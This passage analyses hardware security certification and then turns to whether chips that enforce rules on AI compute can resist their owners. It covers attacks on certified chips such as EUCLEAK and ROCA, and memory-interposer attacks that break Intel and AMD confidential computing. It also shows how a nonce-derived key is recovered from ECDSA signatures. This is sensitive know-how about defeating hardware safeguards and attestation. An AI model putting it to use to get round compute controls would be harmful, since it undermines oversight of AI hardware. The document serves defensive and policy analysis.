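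A further reason for doubt is that the company's founder, in slides from the year of the certificate, listed extending the evaluation to hardware as a future plan (Bolignano, 2019, *Formal Proof of a Secure OS Full Trusted Computing Base*). ProvenRun's current evaluations are for its own products, ProvenBox and ProvenHSM, not for ASPEED controllers.

France certified a version of ProvenCore at EAL7, and Eviden chose ProvenCore, but the advertising phrase "CC EAL7 certified ProvenCore" suggests that the software in the supercomputer has a current certificate. A ProvenRun trade-fair brochure also calls ProvenCore "the only OS with CC EAL7", with no version or date. Bolignano's slides call the level "EAL7 augmented", although the certificate is for plain EAL7. It would be accurate to say that the controller runs a descendant or later port of an operating system whose version 1.0 France certified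 at EAL7 in 2019. If Eviden uses version 1.0 itself, only the hardware and the date differ from what was certified.

### What a certified component can still add

ProvenCore can still be a reasonable choice despite its certificate's limits. Bolignano's slides describe a gateway that protects a server from the internet. The software that handles network traffic on each side is large and likely to contain bugs. A much smaller program, the filter, sits between the two sides and decides which messages may pass. ProvenCore keeps the filter separate from the rest, so an attacker who takes over the network software on the internet side still has to get every message past it.

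The design improves the gateway even though nobody has certified the gateway as a whole. Eviden appears to use ProvenCore in a similar way. The controller also runs OpenBMC, a large open-source management system, and ProvenCore prevents OpenBMC from accessing the most sensitive functions. A flaw in OpenBMC should therefore do less damage than it would on a controller where everything runs together.

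This benefit doesn't depend on the certificate's date, since ProvenCore's code was no weaker the day after the five years ended. If the developers of a new version keep the same design and repeat the proofs for the code they change, much of the original reasoning still applies. The alternatives matter too, and in 2019 ProvenRun said that the next most secure competing product for mobile devices had reached only EAL2+. This is a vendor's comparison, but it is plausible because operating systems rarely go above EAL4.

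The argument holds only if the kernel's isolation works on the new chip and the programs on the trusted side are correct. A misconfigured memory controller or a device with direct access to memory could defeat the isolation, and ProvenCore can't stop a badly written filter from letting a harmful message through. A buyer can ask ProvenRun which version the controller runs, whether the company repeated its proofs and tests for the ASPEED chips, and who checked the result. The buyer would learn more about the supercomputer from the answers than from the 2019 certificate.

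## Do highly certified products resist attack?

Certified security chips withstand most attackers, but independent researchers have recovered secret keys from chips certified as high as EAL6+. The best-known cases are ROCA (2017), Minerva and TPM-Fail (both 2019), and EUCLEAK (2024). In each case the weakness was in cryptographic software that several certified products shared, and the laboratories that evaluated those products had missed it.

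### How a laboratory rates an attack

AVA_VAN.5 requires a product to withstand attackers with high attack potential. For smart cards and similar devices, ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) defines this level in points, drawing on the experience of certifiers and the smart-card industry. ENISA lists a final version dated 16 December 2025 as the current one.

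The laboratory scores an attack in two stages and adds the scores. Identification is the work of developing the attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation is the work of repeating it on another device. The rules assume that a second attacker does this, using written instructions from the first.

| Factor | Range | Most points, identification | Most points, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour to over four months | 6 | 10 |
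| Expertise | Layman to experts in several fields | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information to secrets known to a few of the developer's staff | 9 | 5 |
| Access | Fewer than 10 sample devices to more than 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | None to several kinds of bespoke machine | 7 | 8 |
| Special samples | Test versions with known keys or fewer protections | 9 | Not allowed |

A product passes AVA_VAN.5 if the easiest attack on it scores 31 or more. A score of 25 to 30 is enough only for AVA_VAN.4. An attack also counts as out of reach if any factor is "not practical", for example because an attacker would need 2,000 devices to develop it. A laboratory can therefore extract a key from a chip and still pass the chip if the extraction took enough effort.

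The score depends partly on judgement. ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip, so evaluators often estimate what a full attack would take instead of completing it. The vendor can dispute the estimate before certification. If the vendor and the laboratory can't agree, the certification body decides.

A pass at AVA_VAN.5 means that a competent laboratory with the vendor's design documents, the source code and a few months found no attack below 31 points. The laboratory may have missed such an attack, and the evaluation can't cover attack methods invented later.

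### Four failures compared

Minerva, TPM-Fail and EUCLEAK all concern ECDSA, a widely used method of digital signature. To sign a message, the chip picks a fresh random number *k*. The signature consists of a number *r*, which the chip computes from *k*, and a second number

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*

where *h* is a hash (a short fingerprint) of the message, *d* is the private key and *N* is a public constant. An attacker who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the formula and compute the private key:

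*d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*

A few bits of *k* from each of many signatures are also enough. The chip must therefore hide *k* completely, even from someone who measures how long the calculation takes.

| Case | Certificate | Time unnoticed | Spread | What an attacker needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA | EAL5+ | At least 5 years | 16 certificates, and 119 that refer to them | The public key and rented computers |
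| Minerva | Smart card certified in 2012 | About 7 years | Up to 32 further certificates | Timings of about 2,100 signatures |
| TPM-Fail | EAL4+ | About a year after certification | 6 certificates | Timings of up to 40,000 signatures |
| EUCLEAK | Up to EAL6+ | 14 years | 77 certificates | A few minutes with the device, expertise, and equipment costing €10,000 or more |

### ROCA and the Estonian identity card

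The German manufacturer Infineon supplied its chips with an optional software library that generated RSA keys. RSA is secure only if it is hard to find the two secret primes behind a public key. The library used primes with a particular structure to save time, and an attacker could use that structure to compute the private key from the public key without physical access to the chip. The discoverers estimated that breaking a common 2,048-bit key would cost at most $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing time.

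The warning was slow to reach some of the people who needed it. According to Janovsky and colleagues, two of whom helped discover ROCA, an affected Austrian provider sent a memo to all EU member states on 20 June 2017. The memo named two products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. Estonia's national identity card used a different certified chip with the same library, so the government didn't learn of the problem until early September, shortly before municipal elections in which citizens could vote online with the card. In November it suspended the digital certificates on about 750,000 cards until their holders updated them.

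Infineon fixed the library, and computer makers distributed new firmware for Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), the chips that store a computer's keys and help check its software at start-up. The public vulnerability record listed only TPMs, although most of Infineon's smart cards had the same flaw. Anyone who relied on that record would have missed most of the affected certificates.

### Two timing leaks in 2019

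TPM-Fail affected a TPM from STMicroelectronics that France had certified in 2018. The chip's signing time depended on *k*, so an attacker could collect timings and compute the private key. The researchers tested STMicroelectronics' corrected version and found it resistant. They had identified one affected certificate, but Janovsky and colleagues later found six with the vulnerable firmware.

Minerva was a similar leak in IDProtect, a smart card made by Athena. The card used an Atmel cryptographic library that France had certified separately in 2009. The library's security target described two sets of elliptic-curve functions, one secure and one fast, and made clear that the fast set had no protection against power analysis. The card's developers probably used the fast functions by mistake. If so, Atmel's certificate was accurate, and the error was in how Athena's code used the library. The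 card's own certificate was more than five years old when the researchers announced the flaw.

### EUCLEAK

Infineon's library had a second flaw that lasted much longer than ROCA. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) traces it to the chip's computation of *k*⁻¹, which took a different amount of time depending on the number the chip was working on. Infineon had disguised *k* by multiplying it by a random number, but that number was only 32 bits long, short enough for a computer to try every value.

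Roche works for NinjaLab, a French security company. In 2021 NinjaLab had already extracted a secret key from Google's Titan security key, which contained an NXP chip, but this required about ten hours with the device. For EUCLEAK, Roche first studied a Feitian smart card that accepts custom software, then applied the method to a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device that people plug in to log in to websites. An attacker has to open the case, record the chip's electromagnetic radiation for a few minutes, and spend up to a day computing the key. The attacker must repeat the measurement for each account, and also needs the account's password if it has one.

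Roche counted 77 certificates and 27 maintenance reports for the Infineon chip families concerned. The TPMs among them had passed AVA_VAN.4 and the other chips AVA_VAN.5, and the YubiKey's chip had an EAL6+ certificate. Roche believes that every Infineon security chip running the company's library is vulnerable. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied this.

NinjaLab contacted Infineon, the device makers, and the German and French certifiers on 19 April 2024. On 26 July Infineon reported a working fix, which makes the random number as long as *k*. Yubico, the maker of the YubiKey, had switched to its own library in May, but owners of older YubiKeys can't update them. Swissbit, another maker of login devices, rates the flaw's severity at 4.9 out of 10 in its *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024), which covers firmware older than version 3.35.0.

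According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, BSI issued three new certificates for Infineon TPMs with updated software and announced that the German identity card was not vulnerable. It was then still analysing other products that use Infineon chips. A BSI spokesperson said that manufacturers who build on certified components inform their own customers. An owner several steps down the supply chain therefore depends on each company passing the information on.

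A laboratory that had found EUCLEAK would have had to fail the chips. On ENISA's current scale, identifying the attack scores roughly 13 to 16 points, for several months of work by an expert with specialised equipment and a similar card bought on the open market. Exploiting it adds 9 to 12, for a total of 22 to 28. A certifier might choose slightly different values, but the total would probably stay below the 31 needed to pass.

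### Cases since 2024

In late 2024, the security company NCC Group received a request to reproduce NinjaLab's EUCLEAK attack. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes the reproduction work.

In July 2025 the Polish research company Security Explorations reported that it had extracted a private key from an eSIM card running Kigen's software. An eSIM lets a phone switch operators without a new card. The software ran on a certified Infineon chip, but the weakness was in the Java Card layer above it. Kigen issued a patch. As with Minerva, the chip's strong certificate did not prevent an error in software another company built on top of it.

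### Why evaluations missed the flaws

Infineon's library went through dozens of evaluations, yet outsiders without the source code found the flaw. One reason the evaluations missed it is that they reuse earlier chip evaluations, which makes EAL6 affordable. Under the ENISA rules, a laboratory that evaluates a passport built on a certified chip may test how the passport uses the chip, but it may not use special test samples to evaluate the chip again. A mistake in the first evaluation therefore carries over to every product built on the chip.

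Evaluators also work from a catalogue of known attacks. ENISA encourages them to look for new ones, but they have only a few months. Roche's project took two years with long pauses, and Roche gave it up in the summer of 2023 before returning to it. As far as Roche knows, nobody had shown before that the algorithm Infineon used to compute *k*⁻¹ could leak in this way. This only partly excuses the laboratories, because Roche noticed early on that the duration of this computation varied, and a laboratory with the source code could have looked at why.

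Secrecy keeps most other researchers from helping. Chip makers do not publish their designs, so an outsider has to reconstruct them from measurements. Anderson remarks in *System Evaluation and Assurance* that because probing attacks on smart cards were hard to prevent, the industry turned to protecting less important things, such as the secrecy of the chip's masks. The points system rewards this secrecy, because a design known to only a few employees can earn 9 of the 31 points. An attacker does need to obtain the information, but those points are lost if the documents leak. Secrecy also makes repairs hard to check. NinjaLab declined Infineon's offer of a TPM with the corrected library because it could not verify the fix without the source code.

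Conflicts of interest may also weaken evaluations. The vendor pays the laboratory, and Janovsky and colleagues argue that this gives laboratories a reason to pass products that should fail. They add that the same laboratory usually carries out the yearly reassessments, and that outsiders cannot repeat its tests because the methods and results are confidential. They also cite a 2018 study in which Cohney and colleagues named this conflict of interest as one reason for the US standards agency NIST to move away from its own system of independent test laboratories.

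Vendors can also narrow what the laboratory looks at. In one Norwegian evaluation of a network camera, the security target assumed that no attacker could connect a device to the local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the network interface.

The evidence that the four chip failures happened because vendors pay the laboratories is weak. No one has shown that a laboratory knew of any of these flaws and ignored it, and a public certification body reviewed each evaluation. Shared blind spots explain EUCLEAK at least as well as payment does. But laboratories compete for the vendors' business, so they have little to gain from spending an extra year on a chip that has already passed.

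The security policy model that EAL6 requires did not help either, because none of the four flaws broke the kind of access rule that such a model covers. ROCA came from a poor choice of prime numbers, and the other three were timing leaks.

### Do higher levels go with fewer flaws?

Individual cases can't show whether higher levels help in general, so Janovsky and colleagues matched about 5,400 certificates with the US National Vulnerability Database. Their program compared product names and versions, and 89% of the matches in a manually checked sample were correct. It linked 362 certified products to 3,114 vulnerabilities, about 59% of which became public after certification.

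They then tested whether products with stricter requirements had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A negative number means products with stricter requirements tended to have fewer or less severe vulnerabilities, and a number near zero means little or no relation.

| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
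|---|---|---|
| EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Version control (ALC_CMS) | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Functional specification (ADV_FSP) | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Flaw handling (ALC_FLR) | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Products at higher levels had about as many known vulnerabilities as products at lower levels, but somewhat less severe ones. The rank correlation between EAL and severity was −0.28, so the EAL accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in severity ranks. The mistakes were also of ordinary kinds. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, were the most common, and the eight most common weaknesses in a study of open-source projects were all among the top fifteen in the certified products.

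The correlations don't show that stricter evaluation made flaws less severe. Different types of products tend to be certified at different levels, and more people look for flaws in popular products. The program also counted flaws in parts of a product that the laboratory had never examined. Kaluvuri and colleagues found that the number of claimed security functions varied considerably even among products of the same type that followed a protection profile, so two products at the same level may have little in common.

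Janovsky and colleagues left smart cards out of this analysis, which is its biggest limitation for the top levels. The smart-card industry rarely reports flaws to the database, which linked only ROCA and the Titan flaw to certified cards (23 certificates in total). Smart-card chips hold most EAL6 certificates, so the study provides little evidence about EAL6 and almost none about EAL7.

### 121 problems in the standard's own argument

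Another question is whether the evidence Common Criteria requires would justify trust even if everyone followed the rules. Graydon and Kelly (2013), in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, rewrote the standard as a structured argument, the kind engineers use to show a machine is safe. They put the claim that the product's countermeasures work correctly and are sufficient to minimise risk at the top, and the standard's requirements and the evidence for each below it. Graydon then checked the argument for hidden assumptions, fallacies and evidence that vendors could reasonably have supplied.

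The review produced 173 problems. Graydon and Kelly discarded 52 that did not reflect a fault in the standard, which left 121. Sixty concerned missing or inadequate evidence, 28 concerned misleading or inadequate explanations, and most of the other 33 concerned vague wording. Some of the most serious affect the top levels:

- EAL7 requires formal proofs, but the standard doesn't require a computer to check them, or evidence that the proof tools are reliable.
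- At EAL6 and EAL7, the vendor doesn't have to show that its formal security policy model captures the written requirements correctly.
- No level requires the vendor to measure how much of the code its tests run, although developers of aircraft software do this routinely.
- The vendor supplies source code from which the product could be built, but the evidence that the delivered product came from that code is incomplete.
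- The vendor must explain its choice of assurance requirements, but the explanation doesn't have to be convincing.

The count depends on several weeks of judgement by one analyst, Graydon, who did not claim particular expertise in security. The review left out the separate manual that tells evaluators how to apply the standard, so practice may be stricter than the text. It also predates the standard's 2022 version. French certifiers have since addressed part of the first problem with their rules for proofs in Coq. The second problem matters more as proofs take less effort to produce.

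### What attackers do in practice

Despite these failures, there is little public evidence that criminals steal keys from certified chips. Billions of bank cards, SIM cards and passports contain such chips, and criminals usually find an easier way. For example, about 40 forged bank cards found in 2011 each combined the chip from a stolen card with a second chip that made payment terminals accept any PIN. The forgers did not extract the keys from the original chip. Intelligence agencies may have extracted keys without anyone noticing, so the public record probably understates the problem.

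Roche advises owners of vulnerable YubiKeys to keep using them, because the devices still protect against phishing, a far more common threat than someone stealing the key and opening its case. Roche also recommends a product with a vulnerable secure element over one with no secure element. Roche discovered the flaw and has little reason to play it down, so this advice deserves some weight.

Direct comparisons with uncertified hardware are rare, but in those available the certified chips were harder to attack. TPM-Fail needed about 1,300 timings to recover a key from a firmware TPM that Intel built into its ordinary chipsets, and nearly 40,000 for the certified STMicroelectronics chip. In 2020 researchers at the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken extracted the secrets from a Trezor hardware wallet, which used a general-purpose chip, with about 15 minutes of physical access. They estimated that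 a device for the attack could sell for about $75. EUCLEAK needed a similar amount of time with its target, but the equipment cost more than a hundred times as much and the method took far longer to develop. These are a few selected cases, and nobody appears to have attacked matched samples of certified and uncertified chips with the same effort.

The value of this resistance also depends on what a stolen key can open. ENISA gives the example of a card whose keys the operator blocks within days of its loss, so an attack that takes a week gains nothing. But if a card holds a key that the whole system shares, an attack could still be worthwhile after a year of work.

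## How well can hardware resist an owner who attacks it?

An operator can block a stolen card within days, but nobody blocks a device whose owner is attacking it, because nobody else knows about the attack. Viewers have altered pay-TV cards to get free channels, and players have altered games consoles to run copied games. A company that puts secret data on a rented server also has to consider what the server's owner could do.

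An owner can easily supply two of the factors on ENISA's points scale, time and samples. The top bracket for time is "over four months", but an owner can keep a device for years and wait for someone to publish a better method. A company with 10,000 identical chips can destroy 100 of them in experiments and lose 1% of its stock. The owner also employs the guards and controls the power supply, temperature, software and network.

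Many certificates, such as those of the Arbit data diode and the INTEGRITY-178B kernel, assume that the owner protects the hardware, so they don't cover an owner who attacks it. Smart cards and hardware security modules are the main exceptions, since their makers expect the person holding the device to attack it.

Nvidia sold the CMP 170HX for mining cryptocurrency and disabled much of the capacity of its A100-class chip, but owners eventually found ways around the restriction. In September 2026, about five years after the card went on sale, Krohn (2026), in *FACEB13D exploit*, reported unlocking its full computing performance, 200 trillion operations per second, and all 64 GB of its usable memory. Two months later, Amir (2026), in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, described another method that unlocked 80 GB. The restriction separated one product line from another and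 was not a certified security function, so the case is weak evidence about hardware designed to resist attack. It does show a limit of tamper response, because a sensor that erased a key would have helped Nvidia only if the chip needed that key to use its memory.

### The physical grades of FIPS 140-3

The US standard FIPS 140-3 covers cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that stores keys and encrypts data. NIST runs the certification programme jointly with Canada. Laboratories rate a module from level 1 to level 4 in up to eleven areas, including physical security, and the overall level is the lowest of these. A module can therefore have level 4 physical security and still be level 3 overall.

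| Level | What the hardware must have | What happens when someone tampers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | Nothing |
| 2 | An opaque covering, with seals, coatings or locks that show damage | Traces remain for an inspector |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating, and sensors on any cover or door that opens | Opening a cover erases the secrets |
| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction, sensors for abnormal temperature and voltage, and protection against deliberately induced faults | Penetration erases the secrets at once; abnormal conditions make the module shut down or erase them |

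The module must erase the keys, passwords and similar secrets that it stores unencrypted, and it must do so too quickly for an attacker to interrupt. Encrypted data can stay, because it is unreadable once the key is erased.

At level 4 the laboratory checks for required mechanisms, whereas at AVA_VAN.5 it scores how much effort the easiest attack would take. The standard has an area for side channels, but NIST had set no test thresholds for it when the scheme began. A level 4 certificate therefore gives little assurance against a leak like EUCLEAK.

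Only about a handful of modules have held level 4 overall at any one time, among a thousand or more active certificates. The number has probably fallen recently, because most of these modules were certified under the older FIPS 140-2, and NIST's schedule moved the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to a historical list in September 2026. Nearly all level 4 modules are hardware security modules. The best known are IBM's cryptographic cards, which banks use in mainframes to process payments and PINs. Another is the Keyper, which has guarded the keys that sign the root of the internet's domain name system.

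No published attack appears to have got through the enclosure of an IBM card. In 2001 two Cambridge researchers, Michael Bond and Richard Clayton, extracted keys from an IBM 4758, an early level 4 card, but they exploited a flaw in the software running on it. They did not touch the case, so the sensors had nothing to detect.

### Inside a tamper-responding enclosure

A typical level 4 module is a circuit board in a case, wrapped in a flexible foil that carries fine conductive tracks and sealed in hard resin. A circuit measures the tracks continuously. Drilling, cutting or dissolving the resin breaks a track or connects two of them, which changes the measurement. The circuit then wipes the memory that holds a master key. Because that key encrypts everything else in the module, wiping its few hundred bits makes the rest unreadable.

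Other sensors help ensure that the wiping works. Memory chips keep their contents longer after a power cut when very cold, so a sharp drop in temperature also triggers an erasure. Some modules detect radiation too. Designers also avoid storing a key in the same memory cells for years, because it can leave a physical trace.

The sensors run on a battery while the module sits in a warehouse or a lorry, so they can use very little power. A 3-volt cell with a capacity of one ampere-hour that has to last five years can supply only about 70 microwatts. If the battery runs out, the module loses its secrets just as it would in an attack. Researchers including Vincent Immler have developed battery-free envelopes, in which the module derives its key from the electrical properties of the foil. Damaging the foil destroys the key, even with the power off, but the module can react only when switched on,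 and it has to recover exactly the same key despite ageing and changes in temperature.

False alarms limit how sensitive the sensors can be. IBM has shipped some of its cards in insulated boxes with gel packs, since a very cold journey could make a card erase itself. Suppose, for illustration, that one module in a thousand has a false alarm each year. A bank with twenty modules would wait fifty years on average for its first one, and could then restore the keys from a backup. An operator with 10,000 modules would have about ten a year. A less sensitive sensor causes fewer false alarms but makes it easier for an attacker to avoid detection.

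The enclosure also traps heat, because resin and foil conduct it poorly. IBM's cards manage with this because they use only about 25 watts.

### Four attacks on server memory

Intel and AMD build trusted execution environments into their server processors. Intel's SGX protects single programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. The processor encrypts the protected data before sending it to memory. It also produces remote attestations, which are signed statements of what is running on the machine, for distant customers. Cloud companies sell this as "confidential computing", meaning that even the operator cannot read the customer's data.

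The memory sits on modules that plug into sockets on the main board, so anyone who opens the case can reach the connections. Since 2025, academic researchers have published four attacks that place a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its socket.

| Attack | Published | Cost of equipment | Memory type | Protection affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX |
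| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | Under $50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

The WireTap attack used second-hand electronics to obtain the key that signs SGX attestations, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The Battering RAM attack costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers led the work. Current servers use DDR5 memory, which is faster and harder to intercept than the older DDR4.

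*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that DDR5 was not much of an obstacle. The team extracted an attestation key from Intel machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, which have a newer feature that hides encrypted data from malicious software on the server but not from someone with access to the memory connections. The team spent at most about $1,000 on equipment, which earlier work had estimated would cost around $170,000.

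DDRop goes further because it can alter protected data as well as read it. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), citing the researchers, reports that it is the first attack to do this on an up-to-date TDX system. In TDX's default mode, the researchers read another customer's virtual machine and left it running with no sign of interference. In both that mode and a stronger optional one, they made their own virtual machine pass attestation as if it were running trusted software. According to *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), the $159 covers only parts, at a production run of ten, and excludes research and labour.

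All four attacks require physical access and control of the server's software, which are hard for an outsider to get but which the owner already has. DDRop needs only one short visit to install the interposer, and the attacker does the rest through software. De Meulemeester and colleagues list data-centre staff, tampering during delivery and seizure by the authorities as possible routes to that physical access.

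### What the vendors exclude

Intel and AMD do not dispute these results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three recent generations of Xeon server processors as affected and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same position on TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and on Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. It plans no mitigations for either because the published threat model for SEV-SNP excludes such attacks.

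AMD does sometimes fix flaws that its threat model excludes. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needs physical access, and the company released firmware updates to address it in December 2025. The memory attacks are harder to fix because the weakness lies in the circuits that encrypt memory. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change those circuits in current processors.

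The weakness exists because Intel gave up some protection so that SGX on servers could encrypt 1 TB of memory. An older version for personal computers had stronger protection but could encrypt only 512 MB. Intel has since discontinued the PC version, partly for performance reasons, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is not realistic.

In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) objects to the vendors' defence because physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to withstand. Intel and AMD did publish their exclusions, so a careful buyer could have known. But Schneier is right about what buyers need, since a customer who uses confidential computing to avoid trusting the operator gets no protection once the operator opens the case. Chuang and colleagues found blockchain services that let any machine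 join, wherever it was, if it presented a valid attestation. On one of them, BuilderNet, they showed that a dishonest operator could profit from users' secret transactions without detection.

Some of these services now check that a machine is in a known data centre, or accept only processors on a list. Both measures make the attacks harder for strangers, but they don't help when the data centre's operator is the attacker. They rely on trusting the operator, which the hardware was supposed to make unnecessary.

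### Was Nvidia affected?

Nvidia's confidential computing extends the protected area from the server's processor to the GPU, the chip that does the AI calculations. It requires an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV.

Chuang and colleagues combined a stolen Intel key with a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer, without breaking into a GPU. Two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, then passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no protection. Users would have seen valid evidence that their conversations were private, although the conversations were unprotected. DDRop's forged TDX reports could probably support the same deception, since Nvidia's scheme relies on the same processors.

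Two months before TEE.fail, Nvidia's stated goals in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) included a promise that interposers on the PCIe connection to the GPU and on DDR memory "cannot leak data or code". The paper excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" without defining the term. Nvidia encrypts the PCIe traffic, but it depends on Intel's and AMD's protection for data in the server's main memory. Both companies exclude interposers from what they protect against, so Nvidia had no basis for its promise about DDR memory.

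### What it costs to break 10,000 chips

Equipment prices are only part of an attacker's cost. Let *F* be the fixed cost of developing an attack, *C* the cost of carrying it out on one chip, and *N* the number of chips. If each chip has its own secret, the total is

*F* + *N* × *C*

If all the chips share one secret, the attacker opens a single chip and pays only *F* + *C*, however many chips there are. The figures below are illustrative and assume that developing the attack costs $2 million.

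| Design | Cost per chip attacked (*C*) | Total for 10,000 chips | Average per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared secret | $500 | $2,000,500 | $200 |
| Separate secrets | $50 | $2.5 million | $250 |
| Separate secrets | $500 | $7 million | $700 |
| Separate secrets | $5,000 | $52 million | $5,200 |

Giving each chip its own secret helps little if attacking each extra chip takes only a few minutes. For an attacker with 10,000 chips, doubling the fixed cost adds $200 per chip, while raising *C* from $500 to $5,000 adds $4,500. For an attacker with ten chips, the fixed cost alone is $200,000 per chip. A high fixed cost therefore stops small attackers, but stopping large ones requires a high cost per chip.

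A designer can raise *C* by making each attack slow or likely to ruin the chip. If a chip is worth $30,000 and one attempt in twenty destroys it, the expected loss adds $1,500 to *C*. In the $500 example, the total rises from $7 million to $22 million. But the fixed cost tends to fall over time. De Meulemeester and colleagues have published DDRop's circuit designs and firmware, so the next team can skip most of the development.

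*N* is the number of secrets that the attacker must extract, which can be much smaller than the number of chips. Each Intel server has its own attestation key, but an attacker with one key can forge statements that look genuine, as the test-equipment maker Keysight (2025) explains in its account of WireTap. Chuang and colleagues could sign forged statements for any processor. If a distant verifier accepts any valid key, an attacker can use the key from one broken machine to forge statements for 10,000 others, and the cost falls back to *F* + *C*. The verifier can prevent this by keeping a list of which key belongs to which machine and rejecting a key that appears in too many places.

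Shared secrets also appear in products whose designers knew the risk. The blockchain service Secret Network keeps the same master key in the protected memory of every participating server. Chuang and colleagues attacked a single server and obtained the key for the whole network, whose currency had a market value of $57 million.

Intel may have had a similar problem in Gemini Lake, an older family of low-cost PC processors. In March 2026 a researcher affiliated with Positive Technologies announced that they had extracted a "Global Wrapping Key", which decrypts each device's individual SGX key. Intel (2026) responded that the researcher's machines lacked available security updates and a recommended setting, and that TDX is not affected. If the researcher is right, the individual keys on these processors depended on a shared secret. An attacker might still need access to each device to get its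 encrypted key, in which case *C* would not fall to zero.

### A secure element and an accelerator board

Secure elements, the kind of chip found in bank cards and passports, have the best record of any hardware at resisting attacks by the people who hold them. An AI accelerator board differs from a secure element in almost every way that affects physical protection.

| | Secure element | AI accelerator board |
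|---|---|---|
| Size | A few square millimetres of silicon | About 1,600 square millimetres of processor silicon in Nvidia's Blackwell, plus memory, power circuits and connectors |
| Heat | Thousandths of a watt, up to a fraction of a watt | Around 1,000 watts or more |
| Memory | Inside the chip | In stacks next to the processor, at about 8 terabytes per second |
| Links to other devices | A few contacts or a short-range radio link | 1.8 terabytes per second to other GPUs, plus the host processor and the network |
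| Repair | The issuer replaces the card | Technicians service cooling, power and connections |

Heat is the most obvious obstacle to putting an accelerator into a level 4 enclosure. The board produces around forty times as much heat as an IBM card, so a liquid-cooled metal plate has to press directly against the chip. The envelope would need openings for the coolant, thick power conductors and thousands of fast signals, and sensors would have to cover each opening. A larger envelope also has more surface to monitor and is more likely to raise a false alarm.

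The speed of the links also makes encryption demanding. Intel weakened its memory protection so that it could cover 1 TB on a server, and an accelerator moves data several times faster than a server processor. Nvidia is making progress. Its Blackwell GPUs encrypt the traffic between them, which the previous generation, Hopper, left unencrypted. But data speeds keep rising. According to VentureBeat, the next generation, Rubin, doubles the speed of the links between GPUs to 3.6 terabytes per second and raises memory speed to about 22 terabytes per second.

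The accelerator's memory is harder to tap than a server's because the stacks are in the same package as the processor, with no sockets where an attacker could insert a board, as in the four server attacks. Reaching those connections would probably take a specialised laboratory and put an expensive chip at risk, which raises *C*. But the server's main memory, which holds data on its way to the GPU, is still in sockets.

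If a designer put a secure element on the board and left the rest unprotected, the element would guard its own keys well, but the owner could attack its connection to the processor. None of the four server attacks involved opening the processor. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a workshop that included hardware-security researchers, lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge for AI chips.

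Repairs make it harder to tell an attack from normal work. Nobody repairs a bank card, so any sign that one has been opened is suspicious. If 5% of 10,000 accelerator boards needed servicing each year, again an illustrative figure, technicians would open 500 of them. A tamper-responding board would erase its keys every time, and someone would have to install new ones securely. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers tamper-evident hardware a more suitable goal for AI chips than tamper-proof hardware. With tamper-evident boards, inspectors would need a trustworthy record of all 500 repairs to recognise any opening that was not a repair.

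## Could a chip that enforces rules on AI be made tamper-proof?

Nobody has yet made an AI chip that can enforce rules against an owner determined to break them. Engineers could probably get a few small parts of such a chip certified at EAL6 or EAL7, but the certificate would not cover much of what determines whether the rules hold. How much that matters depends on who the attacker is and whether inspectors can examine the hardware.

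A governance chip is an AI chip, or a module attached to one, that reports on or restricts the AI chip's use. Governments are interested because developers of advanced AI need large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies make, and because exporters lose track of chips after selling them. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who ordered 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

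### Four ways to control a chip

**Location checks** rely on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its own secret key and sends it back. If the reply takes time *t*, the chip can be no farther away than

*d* = *ct*/2

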